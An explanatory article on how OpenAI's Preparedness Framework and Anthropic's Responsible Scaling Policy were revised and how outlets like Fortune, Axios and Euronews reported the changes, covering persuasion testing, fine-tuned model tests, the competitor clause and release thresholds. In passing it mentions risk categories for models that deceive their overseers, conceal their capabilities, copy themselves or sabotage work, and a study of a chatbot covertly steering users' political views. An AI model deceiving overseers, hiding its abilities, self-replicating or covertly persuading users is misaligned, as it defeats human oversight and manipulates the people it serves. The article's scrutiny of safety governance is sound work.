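# News coverage of revisions to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

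## The two frameworks and how they are revised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set out which dangerous abilities the two American AI companies test their models for and what they will do when a model has one. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude. Anthropic issued the first RSP in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a trial version of its framework three months later. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an explainer from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted something similar since Anthropic's first version. OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their documents. Some of those revisions made headlines and the press passed over others, but the prominence of the coverage did not reliably reflect how much a document had changed.

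Both documents cover only the worst outcomes. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic uses the term "catastrophic risk" and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. It addresses lesser harms in other documents, such as its usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with a model.

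### One model under OpenAI's framework

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires staff to test a capable new model before offering it to the public. The tests cover three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. OpenAI also studies abilities in its Research Categories, but does not yet apply the full rules to them. Every model covered by the framework goes through automated tests, and OpenAI decides in advance which score on each will count as a warning. Testers give the best available tools to a copy of the model that hardly ever refuses a request, because an attacker would also try to get past the refusals. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

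The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The committee decides whether the model has reached a capability threshold, which is a written description of a dangerous ability that triggers extra duties once a model has it. Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. High means that the model significantly increases an existing risk. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could have done with the tools of 2021. Critical means that the model creates a new kind of threat. The committee decides by what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", not by the scores alone, and it can ask for a slower and more expensive study, such as work in a real laboratory.

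If a model is rated High, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it must also protect the model against theft. Staff write a Safeguards Report that describes how the harm could occur, the safeguard against each possibility, and how well that safeguard works. Safeguards might include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts for suspicious activity, or restricting the most sensitive uses to vetted customers. OpenAI presents these as examples rather than a checklist and sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently minimize", so an outsider would have trouble determining whether a released model met OpenAI's own rules.

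The Safety Advisory Group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without the group. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board of directors can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

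If the verdict had been Critical, OpenAI would have needed safeguards in place while it was still developing the model, whether or not it planned a release. This part of the framework stayed hypothetical until 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* announced Astra as the first model to reach the Critical level, in the cybersecurity category.

### The same model under Anthropic's policy

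Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, is instead built around a table of four capability thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in a position to sabotage important work, and the automation of research. For each threshold, the table lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the second list if others don't.

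The biology model would reach the threshold for known weapons because it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic's own plan is to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include filters that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users only, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Under the industry column, a developer should make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard at this threshold but does not guarantee it.

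Anthropic publishes its reasoning in a Risk Report, an assessment of the overall risk from its models, every three to six months rather than with each release. But if the biology model is significantly more capable than the models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases the model.

Specialists inside Anthropic draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. They pass their decision to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to keep the company to its public mission. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that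 other developers' models pose the danger anyway. The Trust can also demand an outside review.

The chief executive makes the final decision on an ordinary release at OpenAI and shares that decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic. Both frameworks also take rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's competitor clause lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Some of Anthropic's promises to delay a model depend on whether its rivals are far behind or equally careful.

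### Who can change the rules

Each company wrote its own framework, applies it to itself and can change it. Anthropic (2026) calls the RSP a "voluntary framework", and both companies describe their texts as living documents. OpenAI handles proposed changes the same way it handles releases. The Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

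Anthropic also commits to publishing each new version by the day it takes effect and to recording the differences in a change log. OpenAI attached a change log to version 2, but its rules on updates contain no such requirement. They commit the company to reviewing the framework at least once a year.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU AI Act with its code of practice now require the largest developers to have safety frameworks and publish all or part of them. Both companies address these laws in separate documents, such as the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May, and use the Preparedness Framework and the RSP mainly for voluntary commitments.

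### The versions so far

Anthropic lists nine versions of the RSP on its website, and OpenAI has issued two versions of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2023) labelled the first a beta and made a model's release depend on its post-mitigation score, which is its risk rating with safeguards in place. On 18 August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, for the technology site The Next Web, that a new text was coming. That announcement is the final entry in the table below.

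| Date | Document | In brief |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | RSP 1.0 | First version, with the AI Safety Levels |
| 18 December 2023 | Preparedness Framework, beta | Four risk categories, each with a scale from low to critical |
| 15 October 2024 | RSP 2.0 | Capability thresholds, each with its own safeguards |
| 31 March 2025 | RSP 2.1 | New thresholds for weapons and for AI research |
| 15 April 2025 | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Three Tracked Categories, two thresholds in each |
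| 14 May 2025 | RSP 2.2 | Narrower security standard against insiders |
| 24 February 2026 | RSP 3.0 | Complete rewrite |
| 2 April 2026 | RSP 3.1 | New wording of the AI research threshold |
| 29 April 2026 | RSP 3.2 | More powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| 26 May 2026 | RSP 3.3 | New wording of the threshold for novel weapons |
| 8 July 2026 | RSP 3.4 | AI research threshold again; rules on sharing Risk Reports |
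| 18 August 2026 | Preparedness Framework | Plan for a rewrite (Constantin) |

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December. OpenAI was still referring readers to the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework when it placed Astra at Critical in September 2026.

OpenAI revises its framework much less often than Anthropic does. Almost 16 months passed between OpenAI's beta and version 2, and another 16 before it announced the rewrite. Anthropic released five versions between late February and early July 2026. A newsroom following the RSP closely would have had to assign someone to it nearly every month that spring, mostly for changes of a few sentences. Version numbers help somewhat in deciding which revisions deserve attention, but Anthropic chooses them, so a step from 2.1 to 2.2 shows that Anthropic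 itself considers the change small.

### What a reporter receives

Most journalists who might write about a revision cover technology or business broadly and may have a few hours for the story. The material available to them varies from one revision to the next.

OpenAI published its new framework on 15 April 2025 with a blog post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The post promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most" and described the changes as "targeted improvements". It takes a few minutes to read, while the framework runs to 21 pages and includes a change log of 12 entries. The post does not mention every change in the log. For example, it leaves out that OpenAI was giving less priority to safety drills. Four of the 12 entries begin with "Clarify", including the one on how OpenAI would respond to a rival's dangerous model. A reporter would have had to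 compare that passage with the beta to find out whether OpenAI had explained an old rule or made a new one.

Anthropic also published a post and a full text for version 3.0 in February 2026. The change log entry for 3.0 describes the new version as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the post instead of listing individual changes. For smaller revisions, Anthropic adds a dated note of one sentence to several paragraphs to the policy's web page.

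A redline is a copy of the new text with every insertion and deletion marked. It lets a reader find a reworded footnote in minutes, without relying on the company's description of the changes. Anthropic supplies redlines for five of the nine versions of its policy. It doesn't supply one for version 3.0, but that version was a complete rewrite, so a redline would mark most of the text. Where there is no redline, a reporter has to compare the old and new texts directly, which is tedious but possible because Anthropic keeps all earlier versions online.

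Sometimes a company also offers one outlet an interview before publishing a revision. The reporter benefits from having time to prepare and being able to question the people who made the change. The company gets to explain its reasons before any critic has read the text.

A reporter with all of this information would still have to judge whether the change matters, which is hard even for specialists. Williams and Freund, who study such frameworks professionally, wrote that their first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative" and that they came to a more favourable view after studying it more closely. Reporters on deadline rarely have time for that closer study, and the quickest substitutes are using the company's own description or calling a critic. A story based on either can be accurate in every sentence and still only pass on the company's or the critic's judgment.

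Three questions therefore apply to every revision in the table: what changed in the text, what the press reported as the change, and who judged the change serious or trivial (the company, an outside critic, or the reporter who had read the document).

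## OpenAI in April 2025: which risks and which models are tested

When OpenAI replaced the 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, it stopped testing new models for their ability to persuade people. Axios and Fortune reported this change. OpenAI also narrowed its promise about which versions of a model it would test, and general readers learned of this mainly because a former employee pointed it out.

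### Why persuasion left the framework

The beta had four tracked categories: cybersecurity; persuasion; model autonomy; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI worried about persuasion largely because strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, and a model could produce it for almost nothing. OpenAI therefore rated a model by the human persuasion it could match. A model rated low was about as convincing as a poor article, and one rated medium matched a reputable op-ed or a conversation with an ordinary person. A model rated high would match a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. One rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. OpenAI's recent models had already reached medium, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for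 evaluating AI risks* (2025), published the same day as the new framework.

Version 2 has no persuasion category. OpenAI now requires a risk to meet five criteria before it becomes a Tracked Category, and it credits a similar framework from Meta with part of the idea:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
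- **Severe:** the harm could reach OpenAI's bar of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** the same actor could not have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can stop it from following.

OpenAI wrote that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion," but did not specify which criteria. That sentence has a footnote to the definition of severe harm, so severity was probably the main problem.

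Persuasion arguably passes two of the five tests. A path to harm is easy to describe, and the beta had included one, in which a superhuman persuader becomes a weapon for controlling nation-states. Propaganda is old, but cost counts under the "net new" test, and OpenAI had worried about persuasion because it could cost almost nothing. It is less clear whether persuasion meets the measurability test. OpenAI could measure it well enough to assign ratings, but a score from volunteers in a chat window may not reflect what happens in an election.

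Severity is harder to satisfy. A manipulated election gravely harms a country, but it need not kill anyone, and its cost in dollars is hard to estimate. If the manipulated electorate then starts a war, the harm is large enough, but that causal path is much less plausible. The fifth criterion is also a problem, because persuasion usually works slowly and opponents can answer it. However, people who have been persuaded may not want to change their minds back. This counterargument is strong for a model near the old critical level but fairly weak for one at medium.

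Failing one criterion is enough, so OpenAI's conclusion follows fairly easily from its criteria. The criteria are more debatable, since OpenAI introduced them in the same revision. OpenAI created the Research Categories for abilities that fail the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. It moved nuclear weapons there but did not explain why persuasion couldn't go there too.

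OpenAI said it would handle persuasion by other means. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. Its usage rules bar political campaigning and lobbying, and its staff investigate influence operations. OpenAI also cited its work on standards and state laws for marking AI-generated content, saying that many of these problems need society-wide solutions. Much of this takes effect only after release, whereas under the beta framework a high persuasion score would have blocked a model's release until safeguards lowered the score. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework's purpose was "to focus on catastrophic risks" and that it was not the company's only safety work.

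### What Fortune made of it

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune on 16 April, led with persuasion. According to the headline, OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". That wording is fair in everyday English, but Critical is the highest rating in the framework, and OpenAI had never given it to a model for persuasion. A reader who knew the scale would think that OpenAI had lowered a rating, when it had stopped rating models for persuasion. The article adds to the confusion a few lines later by using "critical risk" in its technical sense, in a passage about releasing a dangerous model after a rival has done so.

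Goldman and Kahn accurately reported in their opening sentence that OpenAI would stop assessing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people. They also reported where OpenAI meant to deal with that risk instead. But they left out the framework's five criteria and its definition of severe harm, which together take up about half a page. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the critics thought OpenAI had misapplied its rules or chosen bad ones.

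Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune that "downgrading deception" was a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. The beta placed its tests for deception under persuasion. Version 2 no longer covers deception of the public, but it still covers models that deceive the people overseeing them, under a Research Category called Undermining Safeguards.

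Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and two other institutes, objected that the decision to leave out persuasion "ignores context", because persuasion may be existentially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or those living in authoritarian states. Most such harm happens to one person at a time, and the framework covers only harm on the scale of thousands of casualties. Her disagreement is really with that definition of harm, and it is reasonable, but OpenAI could accept her point about children and still leave persuasion out.

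Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies deprioritised risks "just as AI systems seem to be inching up" on them. A reporter could have checked this objection more easily than the others. Axios had reported a day earlier that OpenAI's models were rated medium in the category the company removed. That was one level below the rating that would have restricted their release, which makes Bogen's general concern a specific one. The Fortune article doesn't mention the ratings. They don't establish why OpenAI removed the category, since medium was a wide band and the models may have been near the bottom of it.

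The defence came from an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked for anonymity because his employer had not authorised him to speak. He thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He added that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than a weapons attack or a cyberattack. His was the only argument in the article that addressed one of OpenAI's criteria, measurability, but readers could not judge his expertise.

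*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed review on an online forum, shares his view, saying that dropping persuasion "seems right to me". The reviewer was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception, but less so about models changing people's opinions, which had been OpenAI's focus. The review is not friendly to OpenAI, which it calls "very untrustworthy on AI safety".

### The promise to test fine-tuned versions

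Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on selected material so that it gets better at a particular task. A company can use it to test safety, for example by training its own model on virology to find out how much help a determined attacker could eventually get. In the beta, OpenAI promised to run its evaluations on ordinary models and on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector".

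Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed that version 2 no longer required such tests. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote in an X post that Goldman and Kahn quoted. He also said he was happy overall to see the framework updated. The word "quietly" is accurate, since none of the 12 entries in OpenAI's change log mentions fine-tuning. In the closest entry, OpenAI describes the new passage on testing methods as providing "more detail".

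The promise to fine-tune remains in section 3.1 of version 2, but in a much weaker form. OpenAI writes that testers should match the access an attacker would have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". Once a model's weights are public, anyone can fine-tune it. The passage no longer calls for a version trained to be dangerous if the model stays on OpenAI's own servers. Making the low-refusal copy that testers use may take some extra training, but that training removes refusals rather than teaching the model a dangerous subject such as virology.

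Section 3.2 sets out which releases need testing. When OpenAI starts letting customers fine-tune an existing model, or publishes its weights, it must test the model again if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Footnote 6 makes an exception for models that OpenAI derives from one already found to be below High, whether by fine-tuning it, compressing it or training a smaller model to imitate it. Such models will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that their abilities have grown significantly.

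The footnote covers fine-tuned models that OpenAI might release, whereas the promise in the beta covered versions that OpenAI would fine-tune only for testing. Fortune's summary, that the framework "no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models", could refer to either. Adler was substantially right about the test versions, because OpenAI had replaced a general promise with one that applies when it releases the weights. Neither Fortune nor the newsletter Obsolete, which also reported his criticism, printed a reply from OpenAI.

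How much this mattered depends on whether OpenAI had kept the promise. Adler had doubted it in an earlier post, *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, which praised OpenAI as the only company to have committed to such tests but found limited evidence in its public reports that it was carrying them out. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says outright that OpenAI had ignored the fine-tuning part. If so, the revision changed little about OpenAI's testing, though it still removed a written standard that outsiders could hold the company to.

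OpenAI has used the narrower rule at least once. It fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, to test whether an attacker could raise its capability to High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations.

A general reporter could have learned about the change to persuasion from the change log alone. Finding the change to fine-tuning would have meant reading the testing sections of both versions side by side, or knowing someone who remembered the old one. Adler had already written about the fine-tuning promise, so he knew what to look for.

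### Changes that drew little notice

Axios opened its report by saying that OpenAI was "adding new categories for models that could self-replicate or conceal their capabilities". Fortune reported that experts had praised a stronger emphasis on autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. The beta had already covered replication, rating a model critical in the tracked category of model autonomy if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction.

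Version 2 gives replication its own heading as a Research Category with no thresholds, and removes the rule that had applied to it. OpenAI said its account of how the harm would happen was not yet mature enough for a Tracked Category. It disclosed the change in a box on page 7. The change log lists replication among the Research Categories without mentioning its earlier status, which makes Axios' mistake easy to understand. Axios was more accurate about models that conceal their abilities, because the beta had no separate category for that.

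Nuclear and radiological weapons also became a Research Category. OpenAI listed this in its change log, but neither Axios nor Fortune mentioned it. OpenAI explained that it could not fully study the risk on its own, because building a nuclear weapon takes fissile material and specialised equipment, and much of the necessary knowledge is classified. It would still train models to refuse requests for help with these weapons. OpenAI's argument about the difficulty of measuring the risk is sensible. Even so, the demotion was surprising enough to report, since a nuclear explosion meets the tests of severity and immediacy far better than persuasion does.

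The change log omits several other changes to testing. In the beta, OpenAI promised to evaluate models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (a measure of the computing power behind a model) more than doubled. Version 2 requires tests before release, and during development only if OpenAI's forecasts point to a possible severe risk at that stage. OpenAI also promised in the beta that independent third parties would audit the results. It now arranges outside testing if it decides that a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new wording on outside testing "weaker but more honest", because OpenAI had not kept the old commitment.

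The same reviewer welcomed the section on which systems the framework covers. These include major agents that OpenAI uses only internally and "every frontier model" that it plans to release. OpenAI gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but does not define the term. That same week, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Bogen told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of the term as an excuse not to publish evaluations of powerful models, and the reporters gave GPT-4.1 as an example.

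### The departure of the preparedness head

*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, from the newsletter Obsolete, reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had taken over OpenAI's Preparedness team in July 2024, had left the role weeks earlier. He had just announced on LinkedIn that he was now an "intern" on a healthcare team. According to the newsletter, OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework around noon on 15 April, "shortly after Obsolete contacted the company for comment".

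At most, the enquiry could have affected when OpenAI published the framework. OpenAI couldn't have written the 21-page document in a morning, and a spokesperson for the company told Obsolete that Candela had been closely involved in preparing it. Axios also had an interview with Agarwal ready on the same day, which suggests the announcement was planned.

Obsolete also reported, citing the spokesperson, that OpenAI had brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group and that Agarwal had led the group for two months. Axios had presented her case for the new framework but introduced her only as a safety researcher, without telling readers that she chaired the group, which reviews changes to the framework. Neither Axios nor Fortune mentioned Candela's departure.

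Obsolete also asked about a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. The spokesperson referred the newsletter to the new framework and called the company's practices "really rigorous". The framework sets no minimum time for testing, so it could not show whether OpenAI had cut its testing time.

### Later evidence on persuasion

Two articles mentioned OpenAI's decision to remove persuasiveness when Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its own safety framework five months later. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) gave the decision one sentence, and iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* also mentioned it. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for manipulation, including studies with human participants. That weakens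 the argument that persuasion is too difficult to test, although a practical test can still be a poor guide to real-world harm.

Much better evidence on both points arrived in 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI systems and human persuaders moved people on a 100-point scale when arguing for British policy positions in text chats. The AI systems beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 points. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had picked the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers did.

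The advantage came largely from volume. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI systems produced nearly 300 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

These results would put current models well above the beta's medium level, which compared a model with a typical person. It is harder to say whether they reach high, because nobody has measured how persuasive a "country-wide change agent" is. They are well short of critical, which required a model to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system. That is a large share but far from almost everyone, and stating a new opinion in a survey is easier than acting against one's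 own interest.

People in that study had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without such agreement in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot, which for some of them argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for a specific payment had moved by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from no effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

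The main obstacle was getting basic income into the conversation. Velez and colleagues had chosen a topic that should come up often, and partway through the study they added an economics news story and suggested questions to encourage it. Even so, 40% of the people assigned to the stealth chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income.

Together the two studies support the anonymous researcher in Fortune more than his critics. Persuasion can be measured in a laboratory, but the laboratory result can be many times larger than the effect in ordinary use, so a test before release would be a poor guide to the harm. However, the stealth experiment tested only a company covertly steering its own assistant, and Fortune described other dangers too. A political campaign could have a chatbot message voters and argue with them openly, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that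 campaigns have begun doing this. The 21-point figure is more relevant there, if voters stay in the conversation without being paid.

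## OpenAI in April 2025: when a dangerous model may be released

OpenAI's April 2025 revision also changed the rules for releasing a model that tests show is dangerous. OpenAI added a competitor clause, which lets it lower its safeguards if a rival's equally dangerous model has weaker protection. It replaced the beta's release limit, a risk rating of "medium", with a judgement about whether the safeguards are good enough. Fortune presented both changes as a retreat, which was partly right about the competitor clause and mostly wrong about the release limit.

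### The competitor clause in two texts

OpenAI announced the clause in its blog post of 15 April, writing that it may adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It set four conditions. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

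The rule is in section 4.3 of the framework, "Marginal risk", which is about a third of a page long. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what would exist without it. OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected model could raise global risk, and that OpenAI's own safeguards could do less to reduce it. OpenAI could then adjust the safeguards it requires, "but only if" it meets conditions much like those in the post.

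The framework is more precise than the post, and the differences don't always favour OpenAI. The post mentions only a rival that releases a system, while section 4.3 also covers one that develops it. But section 4.3 limits any adjustment to the capability area concerned, so a rival's model that poses biological risks would not justify loosening OpenAI's protections against cyberattacks. It also lets OpenAI change only the level of safeguards, whereas "our requirements" in the post could include testing. Finally, the post leaves out the framework's requirement that OpenAI share information to support its claim that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's. That information would give outsiders something to check besides OpenAI's word.

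OpenAI itself judges whether all the conditions are met. It does not define a "meaningful" increase in risk, and it would struggle to confirm how well a rival protects a model, since much of that protection (such as monitoring accounts for misuse) can't be seen from outside. The requirement to be more careful than a rival is also easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards.

OpenAI's change log listed the competitor clause under "Clarify our focus on marginal risk", though "clarify" was a poor description because the clause was a new rule. The beta had applied a version of the marginal risk idea by rating a model low for weapons risk if it was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, but its limits on release and further development made no exception for what rivals did.

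### How the press reported the conditions

In Fortune, Goldman and Kahn quoted the sentence about adjusting requirements but left out the one after it, which begins with "However", so their article included none of the conditions. They introduced the quotation as a line that critics had objected to, then gave two of those critics' reactions.

Euronews made the clause its main story on 18 April. *OpenAI says it could ‘adjust’ AI model safeguards* (2025) has a more alarming headline than Fortune's on this point, but it quotes both sentences from the post in full, so its first few paragraphs include all four conditions. Its paraphrase is less careful, saying that if another company releases a threatening model, OpenAI "could do the same", although OpenAI had promised to keep its own model better protected. The article also says that OpenAI still classifies risks as low, medium, high or critical,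 three days after Axios reported that the lower two levels were gone.

*OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an article on the AI news site The Decoder, covered the clause in one sentence well down the page. It mentioned only one condition, that overall risk levels "do not increase". OpenAI had written that the adjustment must not *meaningfully* increase them, so the article described a stricter promise than OpenAI had made. Axios had an interview with OpenAI that day but did not mention the clause.

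| | Confirm the change | No meaningful rise in overall risk | Acknowledge publicly | Stay more protective | Share evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, blog post | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Euronews | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The Decoder | No | Yes, without "meaningful" | No | No | No |
| Goldman and Kahn | No | No | No | No | No |
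| Axios | Clause not mentioned | | | | |

None of the four outlets reported the duty to share evidence. Euronews and Fortune quoted the post, which doesn't mention that duty. Euronews attributed the clause to the framework, but the phrase it quoted, "risk landscape", comes from the post. This did little damage, because the post is a reasonable summary of section 4.3. Fortune's omission of the clause's conditions was more serious, because whether the clause is alarming depends largely on them. They appear in the next sentence, where a reporter could have found them without any expertise.

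### Releasing a "critical risk" model

Goldman and Kahn also wrote, in the third paragraph of their Fortune article, that OpenAI might release even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. The claim has some basis in the framework. Section 4.3 applies to rival systems with "High or Critical capability", so OpenAI did allow for adjusting its safeguards even at the highest level.

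But the framework has another rule for models that reach the Critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. According to its table of Tracked Categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified any in April 2025, so it had no Critical standard to lower. It wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before it did.

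Fortune's reading could still be right despite this objection. OpenAI put the instruction to halt in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and if halting counts as a safeguard, section 4.3 might let OpenAI adjust that too. The framework leaves this unclear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed several companies' documents, quotes section 4.3 alongside the passages on Safeguards Reports. That grouping fits the narrower reading, in which the clause affects how strong the safeguards must be but OpenAI must still have them in place.

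A bigger problem is the role Fortune gave to the rival. Under the framework, OpenAI could release a Critical model even if no rival had one, provided its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk both during development and at release. A rival's release would matter only if the rival had protected its model less well, which Fortune's phrase "similar model" leaves out. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity in September 2026, it announced stronger safeguards for the release.

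Fortune could accurately have written that OpenAI might accept weaker safeguards on a High or Critical model if a rival's model had even weaker ones. That would still be newsworthy, and a critic could object to it just as strongly.

### What the old "medium" limit measured

Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. They contrasted this with an apparently much stricter earlier policy, in which OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk".

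The beta already allowed OpenAI to release a dangerous model after taking steps to reduce the danger. OpenAI scored each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them, and only the second, "post-mitigation" score had to be medium or below. If a model scored high without safeguards, OpenAI would hold back its release until safeguards had brought the risk down to medium. OpenAI suggested that restricting the model to trusted parties could be enough.

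A model that can guide someone with one introductory biology course through making a known biological weapon would be rated "high" under both the beta and version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, because their definitions are very similar.

Under the beta, OpenAI tests the model without safeguards and rates its risk as high. It tightens security to prevent theft of the model, trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and adds filters. Then it runs the same tests on the protected version. If that version no longer helps the beginner and gives experts at most some useful help, OpenAI rates its risk as medium and may release it. If it still helps the beginner, the rating stays high, and OpenAI may continue to develop the model but may not release it.

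Under version 2, OpenAI rates a model by testing a copy that hardly ever refuses requests. If OpenAI rates the model High, the rating stays the same whatever safeguards it adds, because the rating now describes what the model can do. OpenAI can release the model once the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership accept the safeguards.

OpenAI could therefore release the same model, with the same refusals and filters, as "medium" under the beta and as "High" under version 2. Fortune compared version 2's rating, which ignores safeguards, with the beta's, which includes them, and this made a change of labels look like a large loosening of the rule. Under the beta, OpenAI could in principle have released even a model that scored critical without safeguards, if it had brought the post-mitigation score down to medium.

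Specialists had also got this rule wrong. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article on the beta from the education company DeepLearning.AI, correctly explained that OpenAI would score each model twice, but then said that OpenAI would not release models scoring high before mitigation or medium after it. Both statements are wrong. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) correctly said that if a model's capabilities are above medium, safeguards should bring the risk back down to medium. A reporter could have found the same answer in the beta, where the sentence setting the limit includes the words "post-mitigation score".

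OpenAI did change how it decides whether safeguards have worked. In the change log, it called re-running the capability tests on a protected model a "flawed approach". It did not explain the flaw there, but the biology example suggests one. A model may refuse every test question and still answer when someone finds a cleverer way to ask. The tests also don't measure safeguards outside the model, such as a team that bans accounts after suspicious requests. Version 2 instead calls for a separate measure of how well each safeguard works, with its own threshold.

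That is probably a better way to find out whether a model is safe to release. But the beta stated how much risk could remain, and version 2 does not. The beta had a definition of "medium" for every category, however speculative, and an outsider could have compared a published score with it. Version 2's phrase "sufficiently minimize" lets the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. Fortune could have reported the loss of a fixed standard without suggesting that OpenAI had once refused to release any model with dangerous abilities.

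OpenAI said it dropped the low and medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. This is a strange reason, since on paper medium had been the limit for every release. It makes more sense if OpenAI had never needed to bring a model down to that limit. OpenAI did write that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. Axios reported that the distinction between low and medium was disappearing but did not mention that medium had been the release limit.

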